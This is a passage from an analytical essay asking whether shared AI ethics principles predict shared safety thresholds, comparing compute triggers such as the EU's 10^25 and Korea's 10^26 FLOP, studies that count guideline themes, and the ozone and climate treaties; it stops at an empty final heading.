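# Does agreement on AI principles predict agreement on concrete safety thresholds?

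## Principles, thresholds and what it means for one to predict the other

Governments, companies and professional bodies have published many statements that artificial intelligence (AI) should be transparent, fair, safe and accountable. These statements closely resemble one another. Some of the same parties have since set thresholds at which a particular duty begins, such as an amount of computing power above which a developer must draw up a risk plan. Whether similar principles predict agreement when the same parties have to choose numbers and tests is an empirical question that is harder to answer than it looks.

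The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), whose principle on safety begins: "AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their entire lifecycle". France, Germany and South Korea are all members, and the text commits them politically but not legally. France and Germany are also subject to the European Union's AI Act, which treats a general-purpose model as a systemic risk once its training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. South Korea set its own threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, in the Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry kept the draft largely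 unchanged, and the decree took effect on 22 January 2026.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. In Europe the developer must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but Korea's safety duties tied to computing power would not apply. Officials in both places could truthfully say they were following the OECD sentence, which rules out "unreasonable" risks without giving a figure for what is reasonable.

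### The basic terms

A principle, such as the OECD sentence, is a general statement of what AI should be or respect, with no test for compliance. A threshold is a stated point at which a specified duty or restriction begins, such as Korea's 10²⁶. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) sort AI thresholds by what they measure, and most of the vocabulary comes from their scheme.

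A compute trigger is based on the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). People often confuse this total with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip runs. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do or help someone do. OpenAI's 2025 policy has one for cyberattacks, which a model reaches if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on "reasonably hardened targets". A risk threshold sets how likely and how large a harm may be. The British nuclear regulator regards a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI has few such thresholds so far. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers' policies typically contain no explicit quantitative risk thresholds.

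A red line prohibits something regardless of the safeguards in place. A ban on giving any AI system control over the launch of nuclear weapons would be a red line. Most capability thresholds are more permissive, because a developer whose model crosses one is usually allowed to continue after adding protections.

Companies put their thresholds in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. These published policies link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, companies run tests called evaluations. In one, an AI agent tries to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, and the evaluators count how many attempts reach the end.

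These texts appeared in a rough order, starting with guidelines. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 of them in *Artificial Intelligence*, 88 per cent of which appeared after 2016. The OECD principles followed in 2019. In 2023 Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks, and a US executive order introduced a compute trigger. In 2024 Google DeepMind published its framework, the EU adopted the AI Act, and companies and governments meeting in Seoul promised to set thresholds for severe risks. California and New York enacted laws on frontier developers in 2025, and Korea's act came into force in January 2026. In July 2026 Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed a method for deriving a common floor, a minimum threshold that all developers would share, though each could set a stricter one.

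### Five choices that turn a principle into a threshold

To turn "AI should be safe" into a rule, people have to settle what to measure, at what level to act, how to check, who decides, and what happens as a result. Two parties can agree on some of these and disagree on others, so it helps to take them one at a time.

The choice of measure comes first because the rest of a threshold depends on it. According to Koessler and colleagues, training compute is easy to count and to forecast before training starts, but it is a very imperfect proxy for danger. Capability is a better proxy but harder to test. Risk is the actual concern, but estimates of it are still highly unreliable. They therefore recommend using compute as an initial filter and capability as the main trigger, with risk thresholds helping to decide where to set the capability thresholds. Parties who choose different measures may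 reach different verdicts on the same model. Google DeepMind defined its cyber threshold by additional expected harm, while OpenAI defined its own by what the model can do. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can therefore meet OpenAI's "High" threshold without yet triggering Google DeepMind's.

Some measures also need a baseline. Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of success compared with a stated baseline without the model. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what other available models and tools already pose. Developers use different baselines, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that if each new model is judged only as a small step beyond the last, total risk can rise without any single comparison showing it.

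When people speak of a threshold, they usually have the choice of level in mind. American aviation rules, for example, limit the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. Setting such a figure involves weighing benefits against harms, deciding how much safety measures may cost, and choosing how to handle uncertainty. An instruction to be safe doesn't settle any of these questions. Two governments equally committed to safety could set very different levels because one expects more benefit from the technology.

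A procedure is the method for finding out whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a sensible standard, that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict. Small details can prevent this. An agent gets further in the simulated network attack when it is allowed to read and write more text. Anterola and colleagues cite gains of up to 59 per cent from a tenfold larger allowance, with no sign of levelling off. Two laboratories could adopt the same threshold word for word and still disagree about whether a model had crossed it, because they used different allowances.

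Someone also has to decide where the threshold lies and whether a given model has crossed it. Most developers decide both themselves, often using internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define acceptable risk. The Korean decree leaves the matter to officials and allows further risk criteria to be added as the technology changes.

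Two governments can set the same compute threshold but attach different duties to it, so comparing only the numbers can overstate their agreement. The 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶ operations, and required developers to notify the government before training and to report the results of safety tests. In Korea, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), crossing the same threshold can oblige an operator to run a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life. The Korean ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

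### What "predict" could mean

"Predict" has a weak sense and a strong one. In the weak sense, knowing that a party endorsed a principle improves a guess about its threshold. In the strong sense, the endorsement helped bring the threshold about. A forecaster needs only the weak sense, but someone who promotes shared principles as a first step towards shared rules needs the strong one.

Either way, we have to judge how close two thresholds are. Compute triggers are easy to compare, since 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ differ by a factor of ten. Capability thresholds are written in sentences, which can't be compared numerically, so the practical substitute is to check which of the five choices the parties match on.

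Three tests are then available.

- The endorser test compares parties. Do those that endorsed a principle set closer thresholds than those that did not?
- The subject test compares topics. Are thresholds closer on the subjects where principles agree most?
- The timing test compares dates. Do thresholds draw together after a joint statement?

Research on treaties shows how the endorser test can mislead. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, states promise not to restrict ordinary payments abroad. The political scientist Beth Simmons had found signatories up to 27 per cent less likely to impose such restrictions than other states. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether signing caused this difference. In data on up to 133 members between 1967 and 1997, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent, starting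 about four years before they signed. The Fund had been encouraging countries to sign once they had lifted their restrictions. Von Stein concluded that the commitment itself had little constraining power. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply, disputes both the statistics and the inference, on the ground that a treaty can both select willing states and constrain them.

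That dispute hardly matters for the weak sense of "predict", because if only willing states sign, a signature is excellent evidence of willingness. But signing the Fund's treaty was informative partly because the Fund screened its signatories, and the OECD Recommendation has no comparable entry condition. A state can adhere to it without having a threshold or any plan to write one. Its endorsement should therefore be weaker evidence for a forecaster than an Article VIII signature was.

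### When nearly everyone has endorsed

The main statistical obstacle is that there are few non-endorsers to compare with endorsers. The OECD counts 47 adherents to its principles. Even China, which is not an OECD member, is a poor example of a country that stayed out, because it belongs to the G20, whose leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text in June 2019. Anterola and colleagues describe the Seoul commitments as adopted by all the frontier developers, which leaves no non-endorsers among those companies.

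A hypothetical example shows how much lopsided endorsement weakens the comparison. Suppose 50 governments have set thresholds that can be compared, and 47 of them endorsed a principle while three did not. If thresholds vary about as much in each group, the uncertainty in the difference between the group averages is proportional to √(1/47 + 1/3), or about 0.60. With 25 governments in each group, it would be √(1/25 + 1/25), or about 0.28. The lopsided sample gives roughly the same precision as 11 governments split evenly. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the three holdouts, any one of which might be unusual for reasons unrelated to AI. If all 50 had endorsed the principle, endorsement could not help predict which governments would later agree on a threshold, because there would be no non-endorsers for comparison. Far fewer than 50 governments have actually set such thresholds.

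The subject test requires statements narrow enough to treat, say, biological and cyber risks separately. Agreement on broad principles does vary by topic. Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73 of their 84 documents and solidarity in six. But nobody has written a capability threshold for solidarity, and leading companies' thresholds concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. All three would fall under Jobin and colleagues' single heading of non-maleficence, which covers safety, security and harm.

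The remaining test, the timing test, compares each party's thresholds before and after the statement, so it needs no holdouts. But it does need thresholds from before the statement, and in mid-2024, around the time of the Seoul promises, Koessler and colleagues could list only three companies with published capability thresholds. Thresholds might also converge after a summit for unrelated reasons, such as monthly improvements in models or new laws. As with Article VIII, some of the change may happen before anyone signs.

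### Copying

A match between two thresholds doesn't show why they match. Holzinger and Knill's *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence* separates the indicators of convergence from its causes. This distinction matters for AI because one cause is imitation, which makes it hard to treat matching cases as independent evidence. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. In 1888 Edward Tylor presented data on marriage customs in 350 cultures as evidence of a general law of social development. Francis Galton objected that some cultures might have borrowed their customs from others, which would leave Tylor with fewer independent cases than he thought.

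Governor Kathy Hochul of New York had legislators rewrite the state's AI safety bill with California's law as the base, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) quotes her praising the result as a "unified benchmark". Where the two laws match, then, they should not be counted as separate judgements that two governments reached independently. Shared principles may have made the borrowing easier, but a wish to spare companies from two sets of rules may have done so too, and the matching text is not enough to tell which.

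The Korean documents are more revealing because they record the alternatives. The Ministry of Science and ICT explained its figure by citing overseas regulatory trends, with the American 10²⁶ standard as an example. An attachment to the same release lists both the EU's 10²⁵ and California's 10²⁶. The ministry chose the higher number, in a decree that it described as favouring promotion over regulation. Korea, the United States and most EU countries had all endorsed the same OECD sentence on safety, so that sentence cannot explain why Korea chose California's threshold over the EU's.

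## What studies that count guidelines have found

The evidence that AI principles agree comes mostly from researchers who collected guidelines, sorted their contents into themes and counted how many documents mentioned each theme. Jessica Fjeld, who led one of these studies, explained its motive in an interview with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020). In early 2018, a new set of principles seemed to come out every other day. There was some "recurring vocabulary," she said, "but how similar was it really?"

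### How a count works

Counting guidelines takes judgment, because researchers have to decide where to look for documents, which ones qualify, what to mark in them and how to group the marks. Jobin and colleagues described their choices in enough detail to follow.

No central database of guidelines existed, so the search began with four web pages that collected links, which yielded 27 documents. The first 200 results from each of six Google searches, on phrases such as "AI principles" and "ethical AI", added 28 more. References inside those documents led to another 17, and 12 more appeared during the analysis, up to 23 April 2019. To qualify, a document had to come from an institution, refer to AI or a closely related concept in its title or description, and express a moral preference for some course of action. It also had to be in English, German, French, Italian or Greek.

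One researcher then labelled every relevant passage, which produced 3,457 codes, 1,180 of them about ethical principles. Two researchers grouped these into themes. Transparency, for example, included passages on explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure. They started with thirteen themes and merged two into others, which left eleven. A document counted once towards a theme, regardless of how much of its text dealt with that theme.

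### The themes that recur

Transparency was the most common theme, appearing in 73 of the 84 documents. Justice and fairness appeared in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Each of the other six themes appeared in fewer than half of the documents, with beneficence the most common at 41.

Other researchers got similar lists. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and found eight themes. *AI Ethics Guidelines* (Ienca and Vayena, 2020), written for a Council of Europe committee, applied the eleven themes from the 2019 study to a larger collection of 116 documents. For *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Hagendorff picked 21 guidelines that he judged relevant to the international debate. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the earlier counts and added a larger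 one covering 200 documents from 37 countries.

The table gives the share of documents that mention each theme in the four smaller studies.

| Study | Documents | Transparency | Fairness | Accountability or responsibility | Privacy | Safety or avoiding harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | 87% | 81% | 71% | 56% | 71% |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | 94% | 100% | 97% | 97% | 81% |
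| Ienca and Vayena | 116 | 87% | 84% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Hagendorff | 21 | 71% | 81% | 81% | 81% | 71% |

Of the four teams, only Fjeld's found a theme that appeared in every document. The most common themes in Corrêa and colleagues' study were much the same. They treated reliability, safety, security and trustworthiness as one principle and found it in 78 per cent of their 200 documents. Emphasis differed a little by type of author. Governments most often called for transparency (89.5 per cent of their documents), companies for reliability (87.5 per cent) and civil-society groups for fairness (88.2 per cent).

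### One word, several demands

Jobin and colleagues qualified these percentages themselves, reporting that the documents' writers differed in how they interpreted a principle, why they thought it important, what they applied it to and how they wanted it carried out.

The guidelines differed on what transparency means, why it matters, where it applies and how to achieve it. Ienca and Vayena divide its meanings into two families: algorithms whose workings experts can follow, and openness by the people who build and use them, such as telling individuals what happens to their data. Most guidelines called for transparency to reduce harm, but others gave legal reasons, aimed to win trust or connected it with democracy. Some applied it to the use of data and others to automated decisions. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mainly proposed audits to achieve it, while companies mostly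 preferred technical solutions.

Jobin and colleagues counted two documents toward the same total for transparency even though they contradict each other. UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions, called for AI that people can understand, as a way to build trust. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, suggested ensuring that AI meets public expectations instead of requiring it to be understandable. Suppose a bank assesses loan applications with a neural network whose decisions nobody can trace but which are accurate and consistent, as the public expects. The union's principle gives the bank a reason to switch to a simpler model that its staff can follow, even if that model makes more mistakes. On the Center's view, the bank may keep the network as long as it performs well.

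Requirements can also differ widely without contradicting each other. Corrêa and colleagues compare a text from Tencent's research institute with one from the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Tencent's researchers want developers to explain AI decisions "when appropriate" and to inform users about a system's purpose, function, limitations and impact. PricewaterhouseCoopers wants people to be able to look inside the model, explore its training data and see the reasoning behind each decision. A company that publishes a good manual but keeps its training data secret would meet Tencent's requirements but not PricewaterhouseCoopers'.

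Governments differ in the same way over privacy. In one case that Corrêa and colleagues take from Fjeld's study, a 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards accepted that AI could gather more information about people than they had consented to give. The Indian government's discussion paper on AI strategy instead called for a huge effort to make the public aware enough to consent effectively.

### What "safety" and "robustness" cover

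Safety is the theme most relevant to thresholds on dangerous capabilities, and its meaning varies at least as much. Jobin and colleagues' heading of non-maleficence covers safety, security, harm, protection, precaution, prevention and the integrity of body or mind. Harm usually meant discrimination, a violation of privacy or physical injury. A German government commission on automated driving was concerned with bodily harm, the software company SAP with discrimination, and Australia's ethics framework with privacy and psychological harm. Accenture's British branch was among the few issuers to mention malicious hacking, which is at least close to the subject of the cyberattack thresholds that AI companies later wrote.

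Robustness usually refers to whether a system keeps working properly. The OECD principle requires AI to function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in other adverse conditions. The 2019 ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert group list resilience to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility under technical robustness and safety. Most of these describe how well a system does its job, so a model could be accurate, reliable and reproducible and still effectively help someone build a biological weapon.

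Guidelines discuss avoiding harm under more than one heading. In Corrêa and colleagues' examples, New Zealand's AI Forum defines fairness as AI systems not unjustly harming people, while the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, connects fairness with social and economic opportunity for all. A researcher looking for agreement on safety could reasonably include or exclude the New Zealand definition.

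Jobin and colleagues also found conflicts between the measures that authors recommended. Some wanted larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, while others wanted individuals to have more control over their data, which would tend to shrink those datasets. More important for thresholds, the 71 per cent includes both authors who demanded that developers avoid harm at all costs and authors who wanted risks balanced against benefits. A threshold based on the first position would be close to zero, while one based on the second could be higher, depending on whose benefits count.

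### Few methods and fewer binding rules

The guidelines impose few binding duties and offer few ways to check compliance. Hagendorff found technical explanations in only two of the 21 he studied: the European expert group's guidelines and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how criminals and states might abuse the technology. He noted that the most popular principles were those for which engineers had technical fixes or could develop them, such as software for detecting bias. So a lack of available methods can't fully explain why so few guidelines included any.

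Corrêa and colleagues checked for the same gap on a larger scale. Only 2 per cent of their documents, or about four, offered practical tools, a category that included self-assessment questionnaires as well as software. Some 98 per cent offered guidance without legal force, and 4.5 per cent proposed binding rules (a document could do both). Even among documents from government institutions, only 18.7 per cent proposed anything binding, so the fact that most organisations have no power to make law does not fully explain the low overall figure.

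Nearly two thirds of these 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, several years before AI companies published their first capability thresholds. That order suits a study of whether agreement on principles predicts agreement on thresholds, but the counts cover only the principles. None of the themes was a numerical limit, and the researchers did not check what the same organisations did when they had to choose one.

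### Counts from 2025 and 2026

The newest large count, Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), covers national strategies instead of ethics guidelines. Faveri and Bhasin searched for strategies from 205 countries and territories and coded 74 national documents, along with regional ones from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic and Baltic states. They marked each goal, approach and principle as present or absent and plotted the totals by year.

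Ethical use of AI appeared as a principle in 68 of the 74 national strategies, or 92 per cent. This principle regularly included privacy, transparency and trust, and explainability and reliability became noticeably more common after 2020. Fewer than 30 strategies focused on legislation and regulation, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation. Human rights appeared as a goal in 23. Governments adopted similar general language but chose different means, a pattern Faveri and Bhasin call "divergence-within-convergence".

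The small number of strategies that focus on regulation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a national AI strategy is largely a plan for economic growth and a government may put its rules in a separate law. Of the 74 strategies, 71 supported national research and 59 aimed to make the country a leader in AI. Faveri and Bhasin make a similar point about national security, which appeared as a goal in only 15 strategies, perhaps because governments deal with it elsewhere.

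A second recent comparison, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), reports that mentions of fairness rose by 45 per cent between 2018 and 2023, those of privacy by 37 per cent and those of transparency by 28 per cent. The paper acknowledges that readers may interpret the documents differently and that such varied texts were hard to code in a standard way, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The upward trend is consistent with the national strategies. Governments now use the shared vocabulary more than they did in 2019, but they still differ over how to act on it.

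Neither result shows that individual governments have moved closer together. In public policy research, convergence means movement over time from different starting points towards a common point. Totals by year of publication can rise because existing strategies change, but also because countries publishing their first strategy adopt the usual wording.

### Why the percentages are soft

Studies that count guidelines can treat a theme as present on the basis of a very brief mention. Hagendorff's table marks safety as present in both Microsoft's 75-word list of principles and the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, a 108,092-word guide from the engineers' association IEEE. Hagendorff was stricter than most, because he ignored isolated mentions unless the whole document consisted of brief mentions. When Ienca and Vayena compared regions, they used an automated search that treated a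 theme as present after a single keyword match. "Precaution" was one of the keywords for non-maleficence, so a document that argued against precaution would still have counted as including that theme.

The breadth of a theme affects the count even more, as Hagendorff's table shows. He treated transparency and explainability as separate themes, and found transparency in 15 of his 21 guidelines and explainability in ten. Jobin and colleagues combined the two and found the combined theme in 87 per cent of their guidelines. Combining them in Hagendorff's table gives almost the same result, 18 guidelines, or 86 per cent. If a guideline has to discuss both, only seven qualify, or 33 per cent.

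Some of the documents also come from the same or related organizations, so a simple count overstates how much independent evidence they provide. Hagendorff's 21 include three reports from the AI Now Institute, two versions of the IEEE guide, and separate lists from Google and DeepMind, which belonged to the same parent company. Google was also a member of the Partnership on AI, whose principles are also on the list. If 84 documents came in groups of four related documents, and the correlation within each group were 0.5, they would contain about as much information as 84/(1 + 3 × 0.5), or roughly 34, independent documents. Nobody has measured the real correlation. Ienca and Vayena also drew on the collections of both Jobin's and Fjeld's teams, so some of the similarity between the rows of the table comes from counting the same texts twice.

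The studies also cover some countries much better than others. American and British organisations issued 34 of the 84 documents in the 2019 study and about 47 of Ienca and Vayena's 116. Apart from the work of international bodies, neither collection contained a document issued from an African or South American country. Corrêa and colleagues tried to improve on this coverage but found only one African document and 11 Chinese ones, although Chinese researchers published more AI papers than American researchers in 2019. They suspect this was partly because of the sources they used and because they could read only English, Portuguese, French, German and Spanish. Faveri and Bhasin left out every strategy that was not in English. The claim of worldwide agreement is therefore weakest for China, where developers are now releasing some of the most capable open models.

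### The case for a shared agenda

The recurring themes are still meaningful. In an interview with Workflow, excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2020), Fjeld named the "convergence around general themes" as a main lesson of the work. People writing about AI could have put many other subjects first, such as solidarity, sustainability and dignity, but each of these appears in fewer than a fifth of the documents in both studies that counted them separately. Ienca and Vayena found that privacy and fairness varied least between Council of Europe members, observer states and the rest of the world, which is hard to attribute to one region's habits.

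They conclude from this that governments could begin making binding rules in the areas covered by the five leading themes. That is a reasonable use of the counts, even if, as the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argues, principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI. Governments are unlikely to negotiate a limit on something that none of them regards as a problem.

This is of limited help with safety thresholds, because the shared agenda mostly leaves out the dangers that those thresholds address. Corrêa and colleagues classed 2 per cent of their documents as concerned mainly with long-term risks, though about half covered both long-term and short-term risks. Hagendorff reported that none of his 21 guidelines discussed existential threats. That is slightly too strong, since one of them, the Asilomar principles that the Future of Life Institute published in 2017, has a single line on "catastrophic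 or existential risks".

His table also allows a small test of whether principles predict thresholds. The principles that DeepMind published in 2017 received no mark for safety, but seven years later Google DeepMind published a framework of capability thresholds. A forecaster with only DeepMind's list would have had no reason to expect those thresholds. The evidence is quite mixed, though, because Google's own list did receive a mark for safety.

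## Arguments about whether shared principles lead to shared thresholds

Philosophers and legal scholars have offered reasons both for and against expecting agreement on a principle to carry over to a threshold. Sceptics stress that AI principles are vague and easy to endorse. Others argue that governments have sometimes started with an equally vague promise and later agreed on numbers.

### Medicine and AI development

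Many AI guidelines contain principles similar to the four that doctors learn in medical ethics: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. These principles influence how doctors and hospitals behave, but Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that medicine has four supports that AI development lacked: a common aim, a professional history, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and ways of holding people to account. Some of these differences have shrunk since 2019.

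Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health, and they have a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first. AI companies owe such a duty mainly to their shareholders, and they have no equivalent of the patient. Of the differences between medicine and AI development, this one has changed least. Even where the law now imposes safety duties, a company that sets its own threshold still weighs it against sales.

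Doctors also inherited standards that their predecessors revised after abuses. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and had no comparable record to draw on when they wrote their safety frameworks, which are only a few years old.

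Hospitals turn principles into decisions through ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents. Mittelstadt found no methods with a similar record in commercial AI development. Companies' evaluations and safety frameworks have done the most to narrow the gap between principles and decisions in this field, but their methods are far from settled.

A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, while a software engineer expelled from a professional association can keep working. Mittelstadt cited a study in which the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics had little effect on engineers' and students' decisions. He also cited a meta-analysis in which codes changed conduct only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. Lawmakers in the EU, California, New York and South Korea have since created legal duties for developers of advanced models. Mittelstadt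 suggested licensing individual developers of high-risk systems, but none of these laws requires it.

Mittelstadt's comparison is therefore a weaker reason than it was in 2019 to expect companies to ignore their promises. But enforcing promises does not necessarily lead different parties to make the same ones. If the EU and Korea both strictly enforce their compute triggers, companies may behave better in both places, but the triggers will still differ by a factor of ten.

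Mittelstadt also argues that fairness and dignity are what philosophers call essentially contested concepts. People can sincerely and reasonably disagree about what they mean, and the disagreement appears only when someone applies them. He adds that agreement on a principle doesn't justify any particular way of carrying it out, so each step from principle to rule needs its own justification. For example, agreeing that AI should be safe doesn't give anyone a reason to prefer a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to one of 10²⁶.

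### Agreeing by leaving something undecided

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that parties to a legal dispute try to agree on a result and on narrow reasons for it, without settling the underlying principle. Two judges might both order an employer to compensate an injured worker, one to deter carelessness and the other because it seems fair. Sunstein also discusses agreement on abstractions in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007). People writing a constitution can all support freedom of speech while disagreeing about which speech it protects.

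AI principles are agreements on abstractions, and the OECD's probably attracted 47 adherents more easily because they contain no figure to dispute. If negotiators leave out numbers because they cannot agree on them, wide support for the text may even be a sign of disagreement about those numbers.

Governments could also reach a common threshold the way the judges reach agreement, by settling on the same number without agreeing much on principles. One government might accept 10²⁶ because it fears biological weapons, and another because its companies want the same rule at home and abroad. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends such agreements for AI policy only as a stopgap, when action is urgent and agreement on theory is remote. It also warns that a loosely worded agreement, such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", may conceal the lack of any shared policy.

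### What an endorsement costs

Signing a code without enforceable obligations "costs developers nothing", in Mittelstadt's words, and can improve their reputation at once, whereas committing to a capability threshold can delay a product launch. Suppose tests show that a model due for release has crossed a company's threshold for biological weapons, and the required safeguards will take another three months to build. The company loses three months of sales, and perhaps some customers to a rival. If it had only endorsed the principle that AI should be safe, it could release the model on schedule and say that it had been careful.

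Companies may make an easy promise whether or not they would accept a strict threshold. When nearly all of them sign a principle, a signature therefore gives a forecaster very little evidence about which ones would accept the threshold. In an invented example, half of all companies would accept it. If 95 per cent of these willing companies and 90 per cent of the others sign the principle, a signature raises the chance that a company is willing from 50 per cent to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent. If 60 per cent of the willing companies but only 10 per cent of the others adopt a burdensome interim rule, adoption raises the chance from 50 per cent to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.10), or about 86 per cent.

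### 243 rules from one principle

A threshold involves five choices: the measure, the level, the procedure, who decides and what happens next. The measure could be compute, capability or risk, for example, and the decision-maker could be the company, an outside auditor or a regulator. If each choice has three defensible options, there are 3⁵ = 243 different rules, all compatible with the statement that AI should be safe. Two parties choosing at random would pick the same rule about 0.4 per cent of the time.

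The exact number is only illustrative. Some choices limit others, since a party that picks compute has little to do except add up operations. If compute allows only one procedure while capability and risk allow three each, the total falls to (1 + 3 + 3) × 27 = 189. But there are far more than three possible levels, and counting them would raise the total. The principle leaves a great deal open with either adjustment.

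Real parties don't choose thresholds at random, however. They like round numbers, which is one reason compute triggers tend to be powers of ten. Officials look at existing laws, as the Korean ministry did, because copying saves work and spares companies from following two sets of rules. Companies read their rivals' policies and may hesitate to be much stricter.

Even a mild pull of this kind makes agreement much more likely. Suppose each of the five choices has one conspicuous option, which each party picks 80 per cent of the time, and two others, which each party picks 10 per cent of the time each. The parties match on any one choice with probability 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.66, and on all five with probability 0.66⁵, or about 12.5 per cent. That is about 30 times the rate for random choices, and none of the increase comes from the shared principle.

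### From Vienna to Montreal

The main argument in favour of principles is that they can establish a subject as a common problem and give governments a forum where they can later negotiate numerical limits. The protection of the ozone layer is the best example.

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention. In *Article 2*, which is on the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) website, they promised to take "appropriate measures" against harm from changes to the ozone layer. They agreed to share research and work towards more specific agreements called protocols, but they set no limits on any chemical.

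Thirty months later, in Montreal, they agreed on numerical limits for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) reproduces the original terms. Each country had to hold its consumption at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. Developing countries with low consumption could wait ten years longer.

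Officials multiplied each chemical's tonnage by its ozone-depleting potential, which reflects how much damage a tonne does. A country's consumption was its production plus imports minus exports, all weighted this way. Suppose that in 1986 a country made 10,000 tonnes of a chemical with a potential of 1 and 5,000 tonnes of another with a potential of 0.8. Its weighted production was 14,000. With weighted imports of 2,000 and exports of 4,000, its consumption was 12,000, so its limit from 1998 would be 6,000.

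The protocol required governments to report their figures every year and to ban imports of the chemicals from countries that had not joined. Any country could adopt stricter measures, so the limits were a shared minimum.

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol handled the wording and the numbers separately. For one UNEP draft of the control measures, a legal group prepared the structure, and the executive director inserted the figures after informal talks in Brussels. According to Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the 50 per cent cut was a compromise between the 95 per cent cut that the United States proposed and the freeze that European governments preferred. Both sides had signed the Vienna Convention, so a forecaster could not have used their signatures to predict which number either would want.

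The convention may still have helped to bring the sides together. Sunstein credits the international process with spreading information about the danger and the cost of substitutes. But between the two agreements, scientists also reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent since 1957, and American manufacturers made progress on substitutes. It is therefore hard to say how much of the second agreement would have happened without the first.

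### From "dangerous" to two degrees

Governments used a similar approach to climate change, with slower and weaker results. In the 1992 UN climate convention, they agreed to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but did not define "dangerous". Sunstein notes that the United States was the first industrialised country to ratify the convention, although it had strongly resisted numerical limits on emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set such limits for wealthy countries, but the United States refused to ratify it. Its early support for the convention was therefore a poor guide to whether it would accept numerical limits.

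Defining danger numerically took even longer. *Article 2 of the UNFCCC*, a review of how scholars interpreted the convention's objective, reports examples of suggested limits from 1 to 4 °C of warming, all compatible with the word "dangerous". *The 2 °C Global Temperature Target and the Evolution of the Long-Term Goal* (Gao, Gao and Zhang, 2017) traces how governments settled on a figure. The Council of the European Union proposed 2 °C in 1996, the Copenhagen conference included it in a non-binding accord in 2009, and governments agreed on it at Cancún in 2010. The 2 °C limit entered a treaty only in 2015, at Paris, along with an aspiration to stay below 1.5 °C.

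Scientists did not set the 2 °C target for global warming. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, never named an unacceptable level of warming, partly because that requires a value judgment. Knutti, Rogelj and colleagues, in *A scientific critique of the two-degree climate change target*, call 2 °C a political compromise between what seemed possible and what seemed desirable. NRDC's *An Argument of Degree* quotes a history of the target as saying that it "emerged nearly by chance". The target's simplicity helped it win support. An expert interviewed by the MIT Climate Portal compares it to a speed limit, an ambitious goal that people could rally around.

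The figure also had less effect than the Montreal numbers. A limit on global temperature doesn't specify what any one country must do. Knutti and colleagues found the limit useful for anchoring discussions but ineffective at triggering the necessary emission cuts.

### Why the results differed

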